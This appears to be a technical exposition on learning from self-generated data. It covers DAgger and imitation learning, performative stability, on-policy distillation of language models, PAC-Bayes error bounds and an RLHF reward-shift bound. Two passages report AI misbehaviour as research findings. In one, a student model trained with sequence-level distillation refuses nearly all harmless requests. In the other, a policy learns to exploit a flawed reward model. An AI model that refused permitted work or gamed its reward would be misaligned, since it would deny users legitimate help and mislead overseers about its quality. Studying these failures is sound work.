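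Ross and colleagues treat all the data from one round as a single loss function. In round t, this function is Risk(θ′, D(θₜ)), where θ′ is the variable. The learner's loss is Risk(θₜ, D(θₜ)), its error on the states it has just visited. The function depends on θₜ, but regret bounds still apply because they hold even when an adversary chooses the loss functions.

Training on all the data so far means choosing the policy with the lowest total loss over past rounds. Online learning calls this rule follow-the-leader. If every loss function has slope at most G and curvature at least m, its regret is at most (G²/2m)(ln T + 1). Dividing by T gives

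average of Risk(θₜ, D(θₜ)) ≤ min over θ′ of the average of Risk(θ′, D(θₜ)) + (G²/2m)(ln T + 1)/T

where the averages run over the T rounds. On the left is the average error of the policies on their own states. The smallest of T numbers can't exceed their average, so at least one policy in the sequence has an error on its own states no larger than the right-hand side.

The minimum on the right, e*, is the ordinary supervised-learning error of the best single policy at imitating the expert on the pooled data. With the bound from the previous section, the cost of some policy in the sequence exceeds the expert's by at most uHe* plus a constant, once the number of rounds reaches about uH (ignoring logarithms).

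The argument makes no assumption about how the states respond to the policy, so the inequality holds even if a tiny change in the policy leads to entirely different states. It also doesn't need independent data across rounds, because conditioning on the earlier rounds is enough for the sampling errors to average out. Ross and colleagues need on the order of H² runs in total. The argument does need curvature, because without it follow-the-leader can jump from one extreme to the other and add regret in every round.

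### Karts, Mario and handwriting

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. A person demonstrated the steering, and a linear model learned to reproduce it from a picture shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. Each method trained for 20 rounds, with one lap of about 1,000 examples per round. The model trained only on the human's laps did not improve with more data, because the laps were nearly all alike and never included a recovery from a mistake. After 15 rounds, DAgger's kart no longer fell off.

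In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. DAgger's players covered an average of 2,980 units on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. The average rose to 3,030 when the expert chose some of the actions, a share that halved each round. Players trained only on the expert's play covered far less distance. They got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumps well before an obstacle, so its play included no examples of getting free once stuck against one.

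The third test was handwriting recognition, one letter at a time, with the previous predicted letter as an extra input. Accuracy was 82% without that input, 83.6% with training on correct previous letters, and 85.5% with DAgger. The gain is small, and a cruder method that trains only on the latest policy's data did about as well here, although it was unstable in the Mario game. Ross and colleagues attribute this to the policy influencing only a small part of the input, which amounts to a small ρ.

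### When the last policy is the worst

The guarantee holds for at least one policy in the sequence, but finding it takes extra test runs for every candidate. Practitioners often skip these runs and keep the last policy, since it was trained on the most data. *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (Cheng and Boots, 2018) shows that the last policy can be the worst in the sequence.

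The example is a control task with two steps. The policy is a single number x, which it uses as its action at both steps. The first action moves the system to state 10x, and the cost is the squared difference between that state and the second action, so policy x has cost (10x − x)² = 81x². In any state, the expert takes the action equal to that state. The best policy is x = 0, which has zero cost.

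Suppose training starts slightly wrong, at x = 1. This policy visits state 10, which the expert labels 10, so the next policy is x = 10. That policy visits state 100, which the expert labels 100. The third policy is the mean of the two labels, 55, because that fits them best, and the fourth is 220. In general, each new x is ten times the mean of all earlier ones. The loss grows every round, so the first policy is the best in the sequence.

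Replacing 10 with ρ extends the recursion to a family of tasks. The next round multiplies the mean of the first n policies by 1 + (ρ − 1)/(n + 1), so over many rounds the mean is roughly proportional to n^(ρ − 1). It grows if ρ is above 1 and shrinks to zero if ρ is below 1.

Cheng and Boots prove that this pattern is general. Their result depends on a ratio ρ, which is εL/m in the notation used for the bank. The numerator is the most that the slope of the loss can change when the policy that generates the states moves by one unit, and the denominator is the curvature of the loss. If ρ is below 1, the sequence converges, and the error of the last policy after T rounds exceeds a floor by at most a constant times T^(2(ρ−1)). The floor is the error that the policy class can't avoid on the states of a single policy. Their example shows that no better rate holds in general.

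The rate is fast only for small ρ. At ρ = 0.5 the excess error falls like 1/T, so cutting it tenfold takes ten times as many rounds. At ρ = 0.9 it takes 100,000 times as many. Retraining on only the latest data is much faster because it multiplies the distance by ρ in every round. In the example with ρ = 0.5, the hundredth policy trained on pooled data is still at a distance of 0.057, while latest-only retraining would have halved the distance 99 times. Pooling therefore slows convergence when the loop would be stable without it, because early mistakes stay in the data. With a fixed number of runs per round, noise also leaves a constant error, so the number of runs must grow over time to remove it.

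When ρ is above 1, adding enough curvature to the loss restores convergence. Cheng and Boots add λ times the loss on the expert's own demonstrations, which divides ρ by 1 + λ, so the example would need λ above 9. This penalty works like the one in Hardt's video platform, except that it pulls the policy towards the expert instead of towards zero. It therefore does little harm if the policy class can imitate the expert closely. Letting the expert take a fixed share of the actions also stabilises the sequence, but it adds an error that doesn't go away. Lee and colleagues adjust the strength of the penalty during training, which reduced the swings between successive policies in simulated balancing and walking tasks.

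They also point out that the original argument's comparison with one policy on pooled states can hide poor performance. A driving policy may do well on the pool because most of those states involve lane-keeping, yet be poor at avoiding collisions. They instead use dynamic regret, which compares each round's policy with the best one for that round's states. Low dynamic regret is the stronger property, but no algorithm can guarantee it without an assumption about how fast the states change.

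### A lottery over models

The same inequality applies to prediction problems with no expert, like the bank's. The left side is the expected loss from picking one of the T models at random and deploying it. The minimum on the right is the loss of the best single replacement on the data that this random deployment induces. If the two are nearly equal, the random choice is a stable mixture, meaning that no single model would have done much better, on average, on the data those models induced.

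Farina and Perdomo proved in 2026 that any no-regret algorithm produces such a mixture, however abruptly the data react. Their learner sees only one example per round, drawn from the distribution its current model brings about. Given the past, the gap between the loss on that example and the expected loss has mean zero, so the gaps cancel in expectation and only the average regret remains. For gradient descent on a convex loss, the mixture is stable to within

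(3/2) · G · W/√T

where W is the width of the allowed range of parameters. With G and W both 1, 10,000 rounds bring the gap down to 0.015. For losses with curvature it shrinks almost like 1/T. Earlier results all required ρ below 1 or a similar limit on how the data respond.

In the jumping example from the credit-scoring case, a model at 1/2 or above leads to an outcome of 0, and any lower model leads to an outcome of 1. No single model is stable here, but a lottery over models can be. Plain retraining alternates between the models 1 and 0, but a lottery over those two would not be stable, because both are always wrong by 1 and a fixed prediction of 1/2 would be wrong by only 1/2. Retraining on all the data, starting from 1, instead gives the models 1, 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on. From the third model on, every second one is exactly 1/2 and leads to a 0, while the others rise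 toward 1/2 from below and lead to a 1.

In the long run, the lottery over these models predicts about 1/2 and produces as many zeros as ones, for which the best single prediction is 1/2. Each model is still unstable on its own, because a model at 1/2 produces only zeros, and refitting it to them would move it to 0. The lottery is stable because a replacement has to do well on the zeros and ones together. In this example, the lottery also approaches the performative optimum.

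A variant of Cheng and Boots's example shows that this is luck. If x can't go above 1,000, the sequence runs 1, 10, 55, 220, 715 and then stays at 1,000, the allowed policy closest to the labels. Regret stops growing, and the lottery that picks a model at random from the sequence becomes more and more stable. But almost every model in the sequence has a loss of 81 million, while x = 0 has zero loss. The inequality limits the loss relative to a benchmark that depends partly on the learner's own models, and here those models make the benchmark very poor. In imitation learning, the benchmark is good if one policy can match the expert everywhere, but a policy that always takes the same action x can't.

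A lottery over thousands of models is also awkward to run, because each model must be deployed before anyone can see how people react to it. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) reduces the number of deployments to roughly d·log(1/r), where d is the number of parameters and r is the allowed gap. The method repeatedly cuts away part of the parameter space, then calculates the lottery's odds.

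The same paper settles when one model can replace the lottery. It requires a slightly stronger form of stability, which looks at slopes instead of losses: averaged over the lottery, moving from each model towards any fixed replacement must promise a gain of at most r, judging by the slope of its loss on its own data. Let θ̄ be the mean of the models in such a lottery and θ* the best model for the data that θ̄ brings about. Then

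Risk(θ̄, D(θ̄)) − Risk(θ*, D(θ̄)) ≤ r + ½(εL − m) · (spread around θ* + spread around θ̄)

where each spread is the average squared distance of the lottery's models from that point. Replacing many models by their mean changes the data, which costs at most an amount proportional to εL, and the curvature m pays for it. If ρ is at most 1, the bracket εL − m is zero or negative, and the mean is itself stable to within r. This covers the borderline case ρ = 1, for which no finite-sample method existed before. The jumping example fails the condition, and there the mean does fail: it lies close to 1/2, and whichever side of the jump it falls on, its own data are all zeros or all ones.

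The loss must be convex. For the concave loss 1 − (z − θ)², Farina and Perdomo construct a case in which every lottery leaves a gap of at least 1/4.

### A stronger language model as the expert

On-policy distillation applies DAgger's idea to language models. A smaller model, the student, writes answers, and a stronger one, the teacher, gives its own next-word probabilities at every point in the student's text. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers have used the method for Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4.

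Their own tests show a typical gain. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters averaged 47.0% on four sets of competition mathematics problems after supervised fine-tuning. Distillation from an 8-billion-parameter teacher, which scored 67.1%, raised this to 50.8%. The chance that at least one of eight attempts was right fell from 71.5% to 67.2%, so the student's answers became more reliable but less varied.

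The data here are the texts at which the student must choose its next word, and the loss is its disagreement with the teacher there. The token-level version of the objective treats the visited texts as given, like the bank's refit, so it follows only the learning term of performative risk. The sequence-level version takes the exact gradient over whole answers, which adds the steering term. This term pushes the student towards texts where it already agrees with the teacher.

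Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026) show in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* that the sequence-level update behaves as if the teacher's probability for each word were multiplied by exp(−c), where c is the disagreement still to come after that word, and then rescaled. Suppose the teacher gives 90% to starting a solution and 10% to refusing, and the student's solutions still differ from the teacher's by c = 4 while its refusals match exactly. The update then pushes the student toward refusing 86% of the time. In an experiment, sequence-level training led a 1.7-billion-parameter student to refuse nearly all of a set of harmless requests, of which the teacher refused 17.5%. Token-level training did not cause this. Strauss and colleagues also prove that the sequence-level version can take exponentially longer on a simple navigation task.

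The no-regret argument carries over best to the token-level version, provided that the disagreement measure is convex. Forward KL divergence, which averages over the teacher's probabilities, is convex in the scores (logits) that the student gives to the possible next words. Reverse KL divergence, which averages over the student's probabilities, is not. If the teacher is evenly split between two words and the student's confidence in one of them rises from 99% to 99.99%, forward KL rises from 1.6 to 3.9. Reverse KL rises only from 0.64 to 0.69 and can never exceed 0.693, so its slope almost vanishes where the student is most wrong. Strauss and colleagues saw this effect when they taught a student programming interfaces newer than the student itself. Forward KL succeeded, while reverse KL did poorly. When the student was already fairly competent, reverse KL did as well as forward KL or better.

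For a student that stores separate scores for every possible text, forward KL gives gradient descent a convex loss, and the average disagreement on the student's own texts falls at least as fast as 1/√T. This average is measured against a benchmark of zero because such a student could copy the teacher exactly. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* proves a stronger result for reverse KL with a purpose-built algorithm, in which the student's total distance from its target grows only like log T. With several teachers, the target is the normalised geometric mean of their probabilities, so any one teacher can make an answer unlikely by giving it a very low probability. If one teacher gives the correct answer 90% and another gives it 0.01%, the target gives it about 3%, while an ordinary average would give it 45%.

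Real students share their parameters across all texts. In Zhang and colleagues' measurements, the probability of a sampled word moved in the direction of the teacher's feedback almost every time when the update used that position alone, but only about half the time when it used a whole batch. The convex theory does not cover updates that interfere like this, and the condition for the last model also requires a curvature that neural networks lack.

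A student that rarely disagrees with its teacher may still do badly if u is large, meaning that the teacher cannot easily recover from a single error. Zhang and colleagues distilled a teacher into a base model that ended its answers with a different special marker. The teacher's feedback suppressed the student's marker, but the student almost never tried the teacher's marker, so it did not learn that one either. It stopped finishing its answers and began to repeat itself, while its measured overlap with the teacher stayed high. When asked to continue these repetitive texts, the teacher also tended to repeat itself. Few positions were wrong, but the teacher could not recover from an error there. Matching the two markers removed the problem.

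A teacher can still act well from states the student has reached. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) reports a test with language-model agents that act in an environment over many steps. The teacher took over from late states where it disagreed most with the untrained student, and it did better than the student from the same states in every environment. So u was not the obstacle there, and drifting into unfamiliar states is at most part of the explanation when such training fails.

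The labels may be at fault instead. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) notes that DAgger treats the expert's label as correct at every step, although many of an agent's actions can be judged only later, when a tool returns a result. Its method finds the student's first error, corrects it, and has the student continue from there. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adds a check on the final answer and applies the teacher's feedback only if it agrees with the result of that check. Without the check, training can reinforce the teacher's errors and erase correct answers that the teacher would not have given. DAgger's guarantee does not prevent this, because it measures error as disagreement with the expert, so losing such an answer counts as an improvement.

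## Error bounds for policies trained on their own data

Developers watch the measured reward during a training run and want to know how accurate it is. For one fixed model and 10,000 i.i.d. examples, the margin of error is 0.014 at 95% confidence. On-policy data are not independent. Dependence between rounds widens the margin only a little, but dependence between steps of a trajectory can widen it a great deal.

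### The average over a whole run

Suppose a model writes one answer per round, receives a loss between 0 and 1, and updates before the next round. After 10,000 rounds, the trainer has one loss from each of 10,000 models. Let Xₜ be the loss in round t minus the expected loss of that round's model. Given any history of earlier rounds, Xₜ has mean zero, because the history determines the model and the answer is a fresh draw from it. The running total of the Xₜ is therefore a martingale.

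The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality limits how far the average of these deviations can stray from zero. Its proof starts from Hoeffding's lemma: if X has mean zero and lies in an interval of length 1, the average of exp(λX) is at most exp(λ²/8). Now consider exp(λ(X₁ + … + Xₙ)). Given the first n − 1 rounds, only the last factor is still random, and it averages at most exp(λ²/8). Removing the rounds in this way, from the last to the first, gives a limit of exp(nλ²/8) for the whole product. The chance that the average deviation reaches t is therefore at most exp(nλ²/8 − nλt). This is smallest at λ = 4t, where it equals exp(−2nt²). Deviations in the other direction double it, so with probability at least 1 − δ,

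|average observed loss − average of Risk(θₜ, D(θₜ))| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

The margin is 0.014 for 10,000 rounds at 95% confidence, the same as in the i.i.d. case. The proof doesn't assume independence or any limit on how strongly the data depend on the model.

The inequality now concerns the average risk of all the models used during training. If the success rate climbs steadily from 20% to 80%, the average is 50%, and the trainer will observe a rate between 48.6% and 51.4%. This range doesn't show how well the final model performs, because the average would have fallen by less than 0.0001 even if the last update had broken that model completely. The DeepSeek run produced about 5.3 million answers, enough to estimate its average success rate to within 0.0006, but that estimate would have the same limitation.

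The guarantee does hold for a model picked at random from all the models, as in a stable mixture. The alternative is to freeze the final model and test it on fresh answers. For a language model on a fixed pool of questions, this test requires few resources and gives an error margin for the model that people will use.

### Choosing a model after the fact

The inequality also covers candidates that never ran, provided one can calculate their loss on other models' data. This is easy in DAgger, because the expert's labels can be used to score any policy on any state. For each candidate chosen in advance, the deviations still average zero given the past. A million candidates therefore widen the margin to 0.030, the same as with i.i.d. data.

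With infinitely many candidates, an error bound that holds for fixed data can fail when new data depend on earlier labels. Consider rules that approve an applicant if their score exceeds a cutoff. On 20 fixed scores, all possible cutoffs produce only 21 different patterns of decisions, so the infinite family behaves like a short list. Suppose instead that each new score falls between the highest score labelled bad so far and the lowest labelled good. A model that keeps testing its own borderline cases would collect data like this. Whatever the labels are, some cutoff fits them all, so 20 rounds allow 2²⁰ patterns, or about a million. If the labels are coin flips, the best cutoff in hindsight makes no errors, even after 20,000 rounds, but no cutoff can predict the next label better than chance.

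Alexander Rakhlin, Karthik Sridharan and Ambuj Tewari developed sequential complexity to measure the capacity of a family of models in this setting. Ordinary measures of capacity are based on how well the family can fit random labels on a fixed list of data points. Sequential complexity replaces the list with a tree, in which the next point depends on the labels so far. Cutoffs have low capacity on lists but the highest possible capacity on trees. For some other families, such as linear models with weights and inputs of limited length, the capacity bounds are of the same order in both cases.

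### Correlated steps within a trajectory

Within a trajectory, the deviations are no longer zero on average given the past, because each state depends on the one before.

Suppose a robot's state is redrawn at random with probability 1% at each step and otherwise stays the same. The correlation between two steps k apart is 0.99ᵏ, so the average reward over 10,000 steps is about as precise as an average of 50 independent draws. An i.i.d. formula applied to all 10,000 steps gives a margin of 0.014, while the margin for 50 independent draws is 0.19.

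The mixing time is the number of steps a process needs to forget where it started. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* uses a version that Paulin introduced for his concentration inequality. For any level a between 0 and 1, count the steps until two copies of the process, started anywhere, have distributions at most a apart, and multiply the count by ((2 − a)/(1 − a))². The smallest product over all a is the mixing time, here written t_mix. For an average of n steps, the margin becomes

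√( t_mix · ln(2/δ) / 2n )

so n correlated steps count as n/t_mix independent ones. The robot's t_mix is about 620, which makes its 10,000 steps worth 16 and the margin 0.34. This is looser than the 0.19 above because the inequality has to cover every process with that mixing time. Under this definition t_mix is never below 4 unless the process has only one state, so even for independent steps the margin is twice Hoeffding's.

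The mixing time depends on the policy, so training can change it. If a policy stays forever in whichever of two rooms it enters first, its mixing time is infinite, and a single trajectory, however long, gives no data about the other room.

None of this matters much for a language model that receives one reward per answer, because each whole answer is then one sample, and the samples within a round are independent.

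### PAC-Bayes

Neural networks have far too many possible settings for a simple count of candidates to be useful. PAC-Bayes bounds replace the count by a distance. Before seeing the data, the trainer fixes a probability distribution P over models, called the prior. After training, the trainer chooses another distribution Q, called the posterior, which may depend on the data in any way. In one standard form for i.i.d. data, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every Q at once,

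average risk under Q ≤ average observed loss under Q + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n )

KL(Q‖P) is the average, over models drawn from Q, of the log ratio of a model's probability under Q to its probability under P. If P spreads its probability evenly over K models and Q picks one of them, KL(Q‖P) equals ln K, the same term that appears in the error bound for choosing from a list of K candidates. KL(Q‖P) is smaller when Q picks a model near the centre of the prior P.

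The bound holds because, for any quantity F that varies from model to model, the average of F under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(F) under P. If F measures the gap between observed loss and risk, the last term averages only over the prior, which was fixed before the data arrived, so an ordinary concentration inequality can bound that term.

With 10,000 examples at 95% confidence, the margin is 0.020 when Q equals P and 0.22 when KL(Q‖P) is 1,000. It becomes useless when KL(Q‖P) is around 20,000. Large networks can quickly reach a divergence that large. For example, two neighbouring layers of 256 units have 65,536 weights between them. If P and Q are normal distributions with the same spread, and training moves each weight by one standard deviation, KL(Q‖P) is 32,768.

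The KL term in a PAC-Bayes bound compares two distributions over a model's parameters, whereas the KL penalty in language-model training compares the probabilities that two models give to answers.

### A certificate for simulated robots

*PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* combines this distance with the mixing time. Its theorem covers T trajectories of H steps each, with rewards between 0 and R_max and a finite mixing time. The average true return of policies drawn from Q falls short of the measured return by at most

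√( R_max² · (1 − γ^(2H)) / (T(1 − γ²)) · t_mix · (KL(Q‖P) + ln(√2/δ)) )

The fraction sums the squares of the largest changes that each step could make to the average return. Because later rewards count for less, a change late in a trajectory has little effect. Earlier PAC-Bayes bounds for reinforcement learning first estimated an error in the value function and then converted it into an error in return. According to the paper, this approach made the required data grow like 1/(1 − γ)⁴ instead of 1/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99, these factors are 100 million and 100.

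The researchers tested the bound on four simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper and Walker2d) using a modified version of Soft Actor-Critic, a standard off-policy algorithm. Training lasted a million steps, and every 20,000 steps the program collected 100 fresh trajectories of 500 steps, optimised the bound on one part of them and computed the certificate on the rest. The certified return rose along with the measured return, and on HalfCheetah the certificate became informative within 100,000 steps. The modified algorithm's final performance was similar to that of unmodified Soft Actor-Critic, and it was better on an Ant task with very delayed rewards.

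The paper's settings (100 trajectories, γ = 0.99 and 90% confidence) are enough to calculate how tight such a certificate can be. The highest possible discounted return is then about 99 times R_max. The table gives the margin, also in multiples of R_max.

| Mixing time | KL = 0 | KL = 100 | KL = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.3 | 14 | 45 |
| 100 | 12 | 72 | 224 |
| 1,000 | 36 | 227 | 710 |

A useful certificate thus needs a posterior close to the prior. The algorithm keeps the two close by moving the prior towards the current posterior during training, which is valid because the next test trajectories are new. Without this step, the KL term grew very large and pulled the policy back towards its starting point.

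The mixing time is harder to defend because nobody can observe it directly. The program estimates it from the correlation of rewards and of state features over time, and keeps the largest estimate so far. Overestimating it only loosens the bound, but underestimating it makes the certificate wrong. In a robustness test on HalfCheetah, the researchers fixed the mixing time at values from 1 to 1,000, and the certificates remained informative even at the high end.

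The proof has a gap in its treatment of importance weights. It assumes that changing one step changes the average return by no more than that step's discounted reward. This is true when the data come from the policy under test, but with importance weights, a different action at the last step can change the weight of the whole trajectory and therefore its entire return. The paper's assumption that weighted rewards stay between 0 and R_max does not rule this out.

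Testing the finished policy on 100 independent trajectories would avoid both difficulties. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a margin of about 11 at the same confidence, with no mixing time, prior or importance weights. The PAC-Bayes bound is tighter only when t_mix and KL are both small. The stronger reason to use it is that one can optimise it during training.

### A reward model trained on older answers

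Reinforcement learning from human feedback adds another source of error because the measured reward comes from a model of human preferences. Developers usually fit this reward model to answers from earlier policies. As training proceeds, the current policy may produce answers of a kind that is rare in the reward model's training data.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the gap between the measured objective and the one that people actually want. The test uses n prompts with k answers each, and the KL penalty has weight τ. To keep the penalty stable, developers often clip the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities to a range from −c to c. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most

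(1 + 2τc) · ( √(ln(4/δ)/2n) + √(ln(4/δ)/2nk) ) + C · √E + τ · B

The part with the two square roots is the sampling error. E is the reward model's mean squared error on its own training distribution, and C measures how far the current policy has moved from that distribution. B is the average amount that clipping removes from the log-ratio. More test data reduces only the sampling error.

With 512 prompts, 16 answers to each, τ = 0.001 and c = 10, the sampling error is at most 0.083 at 95% confidence. Spreading the same 8,192 answers over 8,192 prompts would reduce this bound to 0.033, because 16 answers to one question provide little information about other questions. Tang and colleagues conclude that one answer per prompt is best if every answer takes the same amount of compute. They recommend more if reading a new prompt takes a lot of compute compared with writing another answer.

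The term C · √E covers the familiar failure in which a policy learns to write answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose the reward model is perfect except on one kind of bad answer, which made up 0.1% of its training data. It gives these answers a reward of 1 when the true reward is 0, so its mean squared error on that data is only 0.001. If the policy learns to write such answers 20% of the time, the measured reward is too high by 0.20. C is 6.4 and √E is 0.032, so the bound is also 0.20. A larger test would not reveal this error, because the reward model also grades the test.

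The bound is almost exact in this example, but for long answers it soon becomes useless. C² is the average squared ratio between the probabilities of answers under the current policy and under the reward model's training data. It is at least e raised to the KL divergence between the two. If the divergence is 0.02 per word, it reaches 20 over 1,000 words, and C is at least 22,000. The bound then guarantees nothing for a reward model with an error of 0.001 on its own training data. Developers also cannot calculate this term in practice, because E compares the reward model with the true reward, which preference labels do not measure directly.

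The sampling error calculation requires fresh evaluation data, with prompts drawn independently from the distribution of interest and answers generated by the policy being evaluated. Rewards recorded during training don't qualify, because earlier versions of the policy earned them. Tang and colleagues state that they analyse the finished policy in deployment, not its training.

A PAC-Bayes version of the theorem covers policies that developers choose by looking at the evaluation. It still evaluates each policy on that policy's own answers, so its natural use is choosing among saved checkpoints. Picking the best of 100 checkpoints adds a ln 100 term to the bound and, in the example with 512 prompts, raises the sampling error from 0.083 to 0.124. For a general posterior Q, the proof tunes a free parameter after Q is known, which requires an additional logarithmic term that the theorem omits.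 Choosing one checkpoint from a list avoids this problem. The paper contains no experiments, so it is unknown how tight the bound is on a real model.

### When the sample and the population both react

Data produced by the final model can be easy to sample if they are the model's answers, but not if they are people's reactions to an unreleased model. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, study a developer who tries a model on a sample of users, refits it on their reactions and then releases it to the whole population, whose reactions may differ from the sample's.

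The assumptions resemble those for the retrained bank: a smooth, strongly convex loss, and data that change continuously with the model. The next distribution may also depend on the previous one, so people can remember how earlier models treated them. One result concerns a model that is refitted T times on a reacting sample and then applied to a population that has not yet reacted. Its loss on that population exceeds its loss on the latest sample by at most a sampling term plus a reaction term. The reaction term grows with the share of the sample that changes after a deployment. For a fixed number of rounds, this term goes to zero as the sample grows only if that share does too.

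The effect of refitting depends on a factor that equals ε + ρ in the notation of the bank example. (A refitted model moves at most L/m times as far as its data.) The reaction term grows exponentially with the number of rounds if ε + ρ is above 1 and stays bounded if it is below 1. Requiring ε + ρ to be below 1 is stricter than requiring ρ to be below 1, so retraining may converge to a stable model while the guarantee about new people gets worse.

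The worst case for a model's first release is that people's reactions make its predictions more accurate in the sample and less accurate in the population. Suppose an app puts the chance of a traffic jam at 60%, which is correct if nobody reacts, and drivers' reactions can move the actual chance by ten points either way. With no reaction, the expected squared loss is 0.24. If the test users make jams more likely, at 70%, the measured loss is 0.22. If drivers elsewhere avoid the route and the chance falls to 50%, the loss is 0.26. A larger sample would not shrink this gap of 0.04. Rodemann and colleagues assume only a limit on how far reactions can move the data, so their bounds have to allow for both shifts at once.

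The theory implies a trade-off between changing the data and learning from them. A job centre that uses predictions to send more people on training courses helps more of them, but it then learns less from its records about job seekers in general. Rodemann and colleagues find that the original fit has the tightest guarantee, and they recommend refitting on the changed records to estimate what share of the population will react.

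The example uses German employment records from 1975 to 2017. A logistic regression uses 28 features to predict who will stay unemployed, and a job centre would assign training to those at highest risk. About 3% of the people who lost their jobs in 2012 (1,816 of 60,147) had at least one changed feature after 14 days. After a refit, the bound on the gap is 0.3 nats (the units of logistic loss) with 95% confidence, and 0.29 of that comes from the reaction term. In a partly simulated extension with 41,585 people, the bound grew as the centre assigned training to a larger share of them.

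A bound of 0.3 is weak. Predicting a 50% chance for every job seeker gives a loss of 0.69, so a model with a measured loss of 0.45 would not be guaranteed to beat that guess. The rate in the general theorem also doesn't explain why the sampling term is only 0.01. The term shrinks like n^(−1/d), where d is the number of dimensions of the data. With 28 features and an outcome, going from one person to 60,147 would reduce it by only about a third, so the small value must come from the constants or from a simpler structure in the data.

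Rodemann and colleagues present the case as an illustration because historical records of predictions are usually unavailable. Their calculation treats every changed record as a reaction to the model, although records change for many other reasons. It also assumes that the original sample is a random draw from the population, but job seekers in Bavaria, one of the paper's motivating examples, are not a random draw from Germany.

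### What a bound certifies

All these bounds limit the gap between measured and true reward on a distribution that the theorem specifies. They hold equally for good and bad policies. With 10,000 fresh answers, a policy that solves 10% of its problems has the same error margin, 0.014, as a policy that solves 90%. If a policy has settled on answer A and no longer tries the better answer B, its mediocre reward can still be estimated very accurately.

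The bounds do not determine which policy training will reach. Optimising a bound influences the outcome because the KL term pulls the policy towards the prior. But the resulting guarantee would be equally valid for another policy at the same distance from the prior, and it includes no comparison with the best available policy.

In reinforcement-learning theory, an algorithm is probably approximately correct (PAC) if, with high probability, it returns a policy whose expected reward is within a chosen gap g of the best policy's. Steier reports that for a problem with S states, A actions and H steps, the number of trajectories required is on the order of S·A·H³/g², up to logarithmic factors. With 100 states, 10 actions, 10 steps and a gap of one reward unit out of a possible ten, this is about a million. The algorithms that achieve this rate explore deliberately, while policy gradient tries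 only the actions its current policy samples. For a language model, every partial text is a separate state, and a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of just ten words.

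## A three-answer problem that policy gradient can get wrong

Policy gradient learns only from answers sampled from the current policy, so the policy may stop producing an answer before training has established how good it is. This can happen with a single prompt that has three possible answers, A, B and C, with rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0. The untrained model writes A 10% of the time, B 60% and C 30%. This is a bandit problem in which each answer is an arm.

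A softmax policy keeps a score θ(a) for each answer and turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(θ(a)) / (sum of exp(θ) over all answers)

Raising one score makes that answer more likely and the others less likely. No probability ever reaches exactly zero.

### Where exact gradients lead

Suppose first that the trainer knows all three rewards and can calculate the gradient exactly. The slope of the expected reward J with respect to the score of answer a is

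π(a) · (r(a) − J)

An answer's score therefore rises if its reward is above the current average, and it rises slowly if the answer is rare. At the start the average reward J is 0.58, and the slopes are 0.042 for A, 0.132 for B and −0.174 for C, so the score of B, the second-best answer, rises about three times as fast as that of A, the best. With a learning rate of 1, the probability of A falls to about 9% while that of B climbs to 87%. By then C has almost disappeared, and the average reward rises above B's reward of 0.8. A overtakes B after about 70 updates, and its probability then approaches 1. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) cites a proof that exact softmax policy gradient always converges to the best answer, with a shortfall in reward that shrinks like 1/t after t updates.

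A KL penalty moves the endpoint. The trainer now maximises

(sum of π(a) · r(a)) − τ · KL(π‖ref)

where ref is the untrained model. Consider the policy that multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward/τ) and rescales the results to sum to 1:

π*(a) = ref(a) · exp(r(a)/τ) / Z

Here Z is the rescaling constant. Solving this equation for r(a) and substituting the result into the objective gives τ · ln Z − τ · KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest only when π equals π*, so π* is the only maximum.

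At τ = 0.1, the endpoint probabilities are about 0.55 for A, 0.45 for B and almost 0 for C. At τ = 0.5 they are 0.18, 0.74 and 0.07, so even a perfectly trained policy gives the second-best answer about three times out of four. A is more likely than B only if exp(0.2/τ) exceeds 6, the ratio of B's probability to A's under the reference, which requires τ below about 0.11.

DeepSeek's τ of 0.001 would leave B with almost no probability here. DeepSeek also moved its reference in stages. If each stage reached its own endpoint, the exponents would add up, so five stages at τ = 0.5 would give the same policy as one stage at τ = 0.1. Moving the reference slows the policy's move to A but does not prevent it.

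### A run of second-best answers

In practice, training uses only the rewards of sampled answers. If the policy samples answer a and receives reward r, the update raises the score of a by η · (1 − π(a)) · r, where η is the learning rate, and lowers the score of every other answer b by η · π(b) · r. Averaged over all draws, this update equals the exact gradient step. But a single draw with a positive reward always makes the drawn answer more likely, even if a better one exists.

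Natural policy gradient is a related but faster method. Its exact form adds η · r(a) to the score of each answer a, which multiplies each probability by exp(η · r(a)) and rescales. The KL penalty does the same with 1/τ in place of η. The sampled form of natural policy gradient adds η · r/π(a) to the score of the drawn answer only.

The table follows both methods, with η = 1, through five rounds in which the policy happens to write B every time.

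| Second-best answers in a row | Policy gradient: A | Policy gradient: B | Natural: A | Natural: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 60.0% | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 8.0% | 71.6% | 3.7% | 85.1% |
| 2 | 6.5% | 78.3% | 1.6% | 93.6% |
| 3 | 5.5% | 82.6% | 0.7% | 97.2% |
| 4 | 4.7% | 85.5% | 0.3% | 98.7% |
| 5 | 4.2% | 87.6% | 0.1% | 99.4% |

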